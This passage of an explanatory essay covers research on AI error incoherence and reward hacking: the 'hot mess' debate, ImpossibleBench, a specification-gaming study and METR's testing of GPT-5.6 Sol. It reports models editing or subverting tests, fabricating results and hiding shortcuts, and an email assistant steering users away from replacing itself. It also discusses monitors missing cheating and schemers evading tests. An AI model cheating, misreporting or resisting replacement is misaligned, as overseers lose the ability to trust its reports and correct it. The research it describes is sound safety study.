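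When the team told the models to reason for longer, instead of comparing answers that happened to be long, incoherence fell slightly in all of them except Sonnet 4. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question worked better, reducing variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers and leaving bias unchanged. This suits exam questions but is much harder to use on actions in the world, since a planner can't try ten harvests and average the results.

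On the easier MMLU questions, the larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than the smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent" in the February 2026 version of their blog post.

The researchers also built a toy version of a goal-seeking AI by training small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a simple mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. This gives some reason for optimism, because it suggests that a system learns the right objective before it becomes dangerously good at pursuing one. But the function had a single lowest point, which the researchers chose,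 and developers of real AI systems don't have a target like that.

### When the training objective is wrong

Hägele and his co-authors raise this problem. They split bias into the gap between how the system behaves on average and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what its developers wanted. They think the second gap hardly mattered in their tasks, since an exam question has a right answer. But they worry that where the objective is badly specified, the second gap would come to dominate the error, because the first gap and the variance would both shrink towards zero as systems became more capable.

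For example, suppose for simplicity that the sources of error add up. A system has 100 units of error, of which 60 are variance, 30 come from failing to learn the training objective, and 10 come from the objective itself being wrong. Each new generation halves the first two and leaves the third unchanged. After five generations, the total is about 13 units, and the share that comes from the wrong objective has risen from 10% to 78%.

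This is close to the pessimist's argument that an accurate model doesn't repair a wrong objective, so the hot mess theory is a weaker objection to the Goodhart problem than it first appears. It gives some reason to doubt that a system will single-mindedly pursue a strange goal that nobody trained into it. But the planner who wants only steel is doing what somebody told him to do, and Hägele and colleagues say their results make research on badly chosen training goals relatively more important.

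### The argument over the word "incoherent"

The paper annoyed a number of people who worry about AI catastrophe. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM describes a system with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth. It hardly ever goes wrong, but it counts as almost perfectly incoherent because nearly all of its error is variance. He asks whether this is supposed to reassure him that the system won't pursue goals contrary to his interests. By the same definition, a superintelligence that had entirely taken over from humans could easily count as more incoherent than they are, and a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as highly coherent.

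Sohl-Dickstein replied that the system with the tiny error would be much better to face. If it pursued a goal it wasn't trained for, he said, that goal would vary between runs and over time. He made an exception for a system trained directly towards a goal that conflicts with people's interests.

They seem to be thinking of different dangers. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a computer without authorization in one run out of a thousand. By the arithmetic of the exam question, it is 99.9% incoherent. If people run it a million times a year, it will break into about a thousand computers, perhaps very competently each time. The measure compares different runs and does not capture how well the agent pursues its aim within one. But a takeover would presumably need many runs to work towards the same end over a long period, and occasional lapses with unrelated aims would not do that. Sohl-Dickstein's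 answer is therefore more reassuring about takeovers than about break-ins.

The research team conceded part of this in another reply to RobertM. It said that "cross-sample error-consistency" or something like it would be a more precise name for what it had measured, and that it had not studied whether the errors within a single run are consistent with each other. It also agreed that some of its writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein apologized for the blog post, calling parts of it sloppy, and the team revised it. *From Drift to Hot Mess*, a later post on LessWrong, attributes most of the dispute to people using "coherence" to mean several different things.

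Sohl-Dickstein still defended the paper. RobertM had argued that incoherence stayed the same or fell with model size in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this depends on how the experiments are weighed, since incoherence rose in both the toy model and the survey. RobertM had also pointed out that AI companies are working very hard to build systems that pursue difficult goals over long periods. Sohl-Dickstein replied that companies are trying to reduce total error, regardless of how it divides between bias and variance. He thinks the question is what the remaining failures will look like, and he trusts measurements on small systems more than thought experiments to answer it.

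RobertM thinks the experiments could also miss a system that hides its aims, because it would look friendly and a bit erratic while anyone was measuring it. Sohl-Dickstein says such a schemer would show up as bias, since it consistently brings about an outcome people don't want. That seems right if the test catches the schemer acting on its aims, but a competent schemer would try to avoid doing so during a test.

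One commenter noted, as neither man had, that randomness is sometimes the best strategy. A perfect player of rock, paper, scissors chooses unpredictably every time, which would be a fault under any measure that treats all variation as noise.

The other commenter defended the paper with the example of a program trained on a video game where it had to reach a coin. The program instead learned to travel to the right, and it did so consistently and skilfully. If an AI's skills generalize to new situations better than its aims do, as pessimists expect, its failures should look like this one. Finding mostly scattered errors in very capable systems would therefore be some evidence that the pessimists are wrong, though the commenter didn't claim it would be strong evidence.

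### Tests that no honest program can pass

The coin-seeking program may have had no information that anybody wanted the coin. Current language models are a better test of the pessimist's claim because they can read instructions. Many of them reward hack, meaning they score well on a test without doing the task the test was meant to measure.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the automatic tests for programming tasks from two existing collections so that no correct program could pass them. In one version they changed the result a test expects, for example requiring 3 from a function that should return 2, and in the other they added a test that contradicts an existing one. They told the models that the written task description took priority over the tests, so any model that passed had cheated.

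OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the larger software tasks in which a single expected value was wrong, so passing meant cheating. It passed only 2.9% of the short programming puzzles altered in the same way. More capable models generally cheated more often. This could partly be because cheating takes some skill, since a weak model that tries to cheat and fails scores the same as an honest one.

Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others followed that instruction literally but redefined what "equal" meant in the program so that every comparison came out true, or made the program count how many times it had run so that it could give different answers to the same question. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 used a wider range of tricks.

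A program that gives two answers to the same question is useful only for passing two contradictory tests, so it is hard to see how a model could write one by accident. In these cases the model evidently knew what the tests required, and it could tell from the description that writing such a program was not the task. The optimist's explanation of the backyard furnaces, that the people in charge misunderstood how the world works, does not apply here.

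A model might still have been wrong about what the user wanted, since many programmers who ask for code that passes the tests want exactly that. Zhong and his co-authors varied the instructions, which helps test this possibility. The loosest wording asked the model to follow the description and pass all the tests, which it could not do honestly. The strictest told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. They also tried letting the model submit a short phrase when it thought a human should step in, which ended the task immediately.

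| GPT-5 on tasks with contradictory tests | Cheating rate |
| --- | --- |
| Short puzzles, loose instructions | 92% |
| Short puzzles, strictest instructions | 1% |
| Larger software tasks, loose instructions | 66% |
| Larger software tasks, strict instructions | 54% |
| Larger software tasks, strict instructions and a way out | 9% |

The first two rows look like a misunderstanding, because GPT-5 almost always complied when told clearly what the user wanted, much like Garriga-Alonso's insider trader. But o3 got the same strict instructions on the puzzles and still cheated a third of the time. On the larger software tasks, clear instructions made only a modest difference to GPT-5, which cheated in more than half of them after being told to stop if the tests were wrong. A misunderstanding of what the user wants can't easily explain cheating after an instruction like that.

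The last row is the most interesting, because GPT-5 had to notice that the task was faulty to use the way out. It did so in most of the cases where it would otherwise have cheated, so it could probably have noticed the fault without being offered a way out. The way out also cut o3's rate from 49% to 12%, although it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Both OpenAI models behaved as if they had to finish with something that the tests would accept, and they cheated much less once there was another accepted way to finish, so they don't seem to have cheated for its own sake. The cadres of Guangshan county were in a similar position in 1959, when their superiors would accept a full levy of grain but not a report that the harvest had failed.

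This suggests a fairly shallow wrong objective that a change in the rules can often get around. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, though the models also did worse on the ordinary versions of the tasks. Letting models retry after a failed attempt raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

Other AI models acting as monitors caught 86 to 89% of the cheating on the short puzzles, but only 42 to 65% on the larger software tasks, where cheating was most common. Unless the checks improve, an owner who relies on checking the work afterwards will tend to miss cheating where there is most of it.

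### What training adds

ImpossibleBench covers only programming. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, five of which don't involve code. They count a model as gaming its specification if it does something that scores highly but that its developers or users didn't intend.

Two of their designs are good at telling a motive from sloppiness. In one, the model is a customer service agent that must send every customer a link for rating the conversation. A forgetful agent would leave out the link as often for happy customers as for angry ones, so the researchers counted only how much more often it left out the link for angry ones. In the other, an assistant sorts a user's email, and one message recommends replacing some software with something better. The researchers measured whether the assistant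 told the user to ignore this message more often when the software to be replaced was the assistant itself.

The other settings test what the model does when it can't succeed honestly. A sales agent that hasn't met its quota on the last day of the quarter can meet it by logging somebody else's sale. In a data-entry task, one of the source files is empty, and the scoring program checks only for an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that the article it had to summarize was missing, read the scoring program, and made up a summary. Officials who invented grain to fill a column in a report did much the same thing.

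Every leading model tested gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so the most, and the two Claude models the least.

They then compared four pairs of open models in which developers had made the second by giving the first the reinforcement learning that companies use to improve reasoning. The trained model gamed more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% on the programming tasks and 43% on the others. If a model had cheated in 10 out of 100 runs before the training, we would therefore expect it to cheat in about 40 afterwards on programming tasks and about 14 on the others. Much of this training uses programming problems, which may explain the difference.

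This result supports the pessimist's view, because training that makes a model better at raising a score also makes it more likely to cheat to raise it. Part of the increase in cheating may come from skill, however, since some of the untrained models couldn't get far enough in the data-entry task to have a chance to cheat. It's also unclear whether the trained models reason more about how they will be scored or only write such reasoning down more often.

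All six models for which Nishimura-Gasparian and his co-authors could vary the reasoning effort cheated more with high effort than with low, though in three cases the difference was within the margin of error. If cheating were a slip that models make in haste, more time to think should have reduced it. The two Claude models, however, cheated as much or more with no reasoning at all. The effect also went both ways within particular settings. On the sales task, more thought made the Claude models more honest and made o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro less so.

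Instructions helped here, as they did in ImpossibleBench. Telling a model not to exploit a particular feature of the task, or letting it give up, reduced gaming substantially without eliminating it. A Goodhart problem that a clear instruction can reduce is much less alarming than the ones in pessimists' thought experiments, but someone has to know which feature the instruction should mention.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

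The most striking case so far is GPT-5.6 Sol, a flagship model that OpenAI launched in 2026. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested it before release and published the results on 26 June (METR, 2026). METR gave the model over 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. It uses the results to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

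METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR normally counts a run in which the model cheats as a failure, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting the cheating runs as successes raised the figure to more than 270 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. METR doesn't consider either figure reliable.

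METR can check its results better than Mao's government could check its harvest reports, because METR can read the full record of each run, including the model's reasoning. But a measure that had worked fairly well for earlier models stopped working for a later one that did more to get around it.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited faults in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions, and then tried to hide what it had done. Hiding an action is fairly good evidence of knowing that somebody would object to it. In documentation quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges instances of the model "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

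This is evidence about what a model knows more than about any lasting objective. A model that learned in training that certain kinds of output score well could hide its shortcuts out of habit, without having any goal that lasts beyond the task. The habit is still bad for anyone who relies on the results, because a fabricated result looks just like a real one.

The cheating has features of both kinds of failure in the hot mess debate. A model that cheats on a given task in half of its attempts is 50% incoherent by the calculation used for the exam question, because its next attempt is unpredictable. When it does cheat, though, it may find the loophole, use it and hide it without any sign of confusion. A capable system can pursue the wrong objective inconsistently and still be very good at pursuing it.

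### Whether newer models cheat less

An optimist could say that reward hacking is the kind of early, small accident that companies notice and fix. The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic's models. Zhong and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, found that Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7. Improvements between OpenAI's models were smaller. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, another post on LessWrong, reports a similar result on different tests, including ones for cheating at chess and interfering with a shutdown. Claude Opus 4 cheated less than Claude 3.7, but so did Claude 3.5, which is older than both.

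The rate rose and then fell as the models became more capable, so capability alone can't explain it. According to Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, Anthropic has given part of the explanation, which is that training sometimes rewarded Claude 3.7 for writing programs that handled only the specific test cases, and the model kept doing this afterwards. Developers who know about such a flaw in training can correct it, just as a planner who learned that the harvest reports were false could have sent people back to the farms.

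Claude 3.7 cheated more than other Claude models on programming tasks with impossible tests, but it was one of the two most honest models in the eight settings that Nishimura-Gasparian and his co-authors used. A company that measured its progress with only one of these evaluations could easily fix the behaviour it covers and leave other cheating in place, so by Goodhart's law its score would stop being a good measure of cheating.

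OpenAI's models show less sign of steady improvement. In 2025 METR reported that o3 had replaced the function the scoring program used to read the time, one of several increasingly sophisticated tricks METR found among that year's leading models. On the LessWrong tests, o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to. GPT-5, a newer model, obeyed the strictest instructions much more reliably than o3 but cheated more on the larger software tasks with contradictory tests (54% against 49%). A year after METR's report on o3, GPT-5.6 Sol set a new record for cheating.

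The optimist can point to a real success at one company and the pessimist to a trend at another, but neither is much evidence about far more capable systems. So far, researchers have measured only the cheating they caught. METR could examine GPT-5.6 Sol closely because OpenAI gave it access to the model's raw reasoning before release, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report before METR could publish it.
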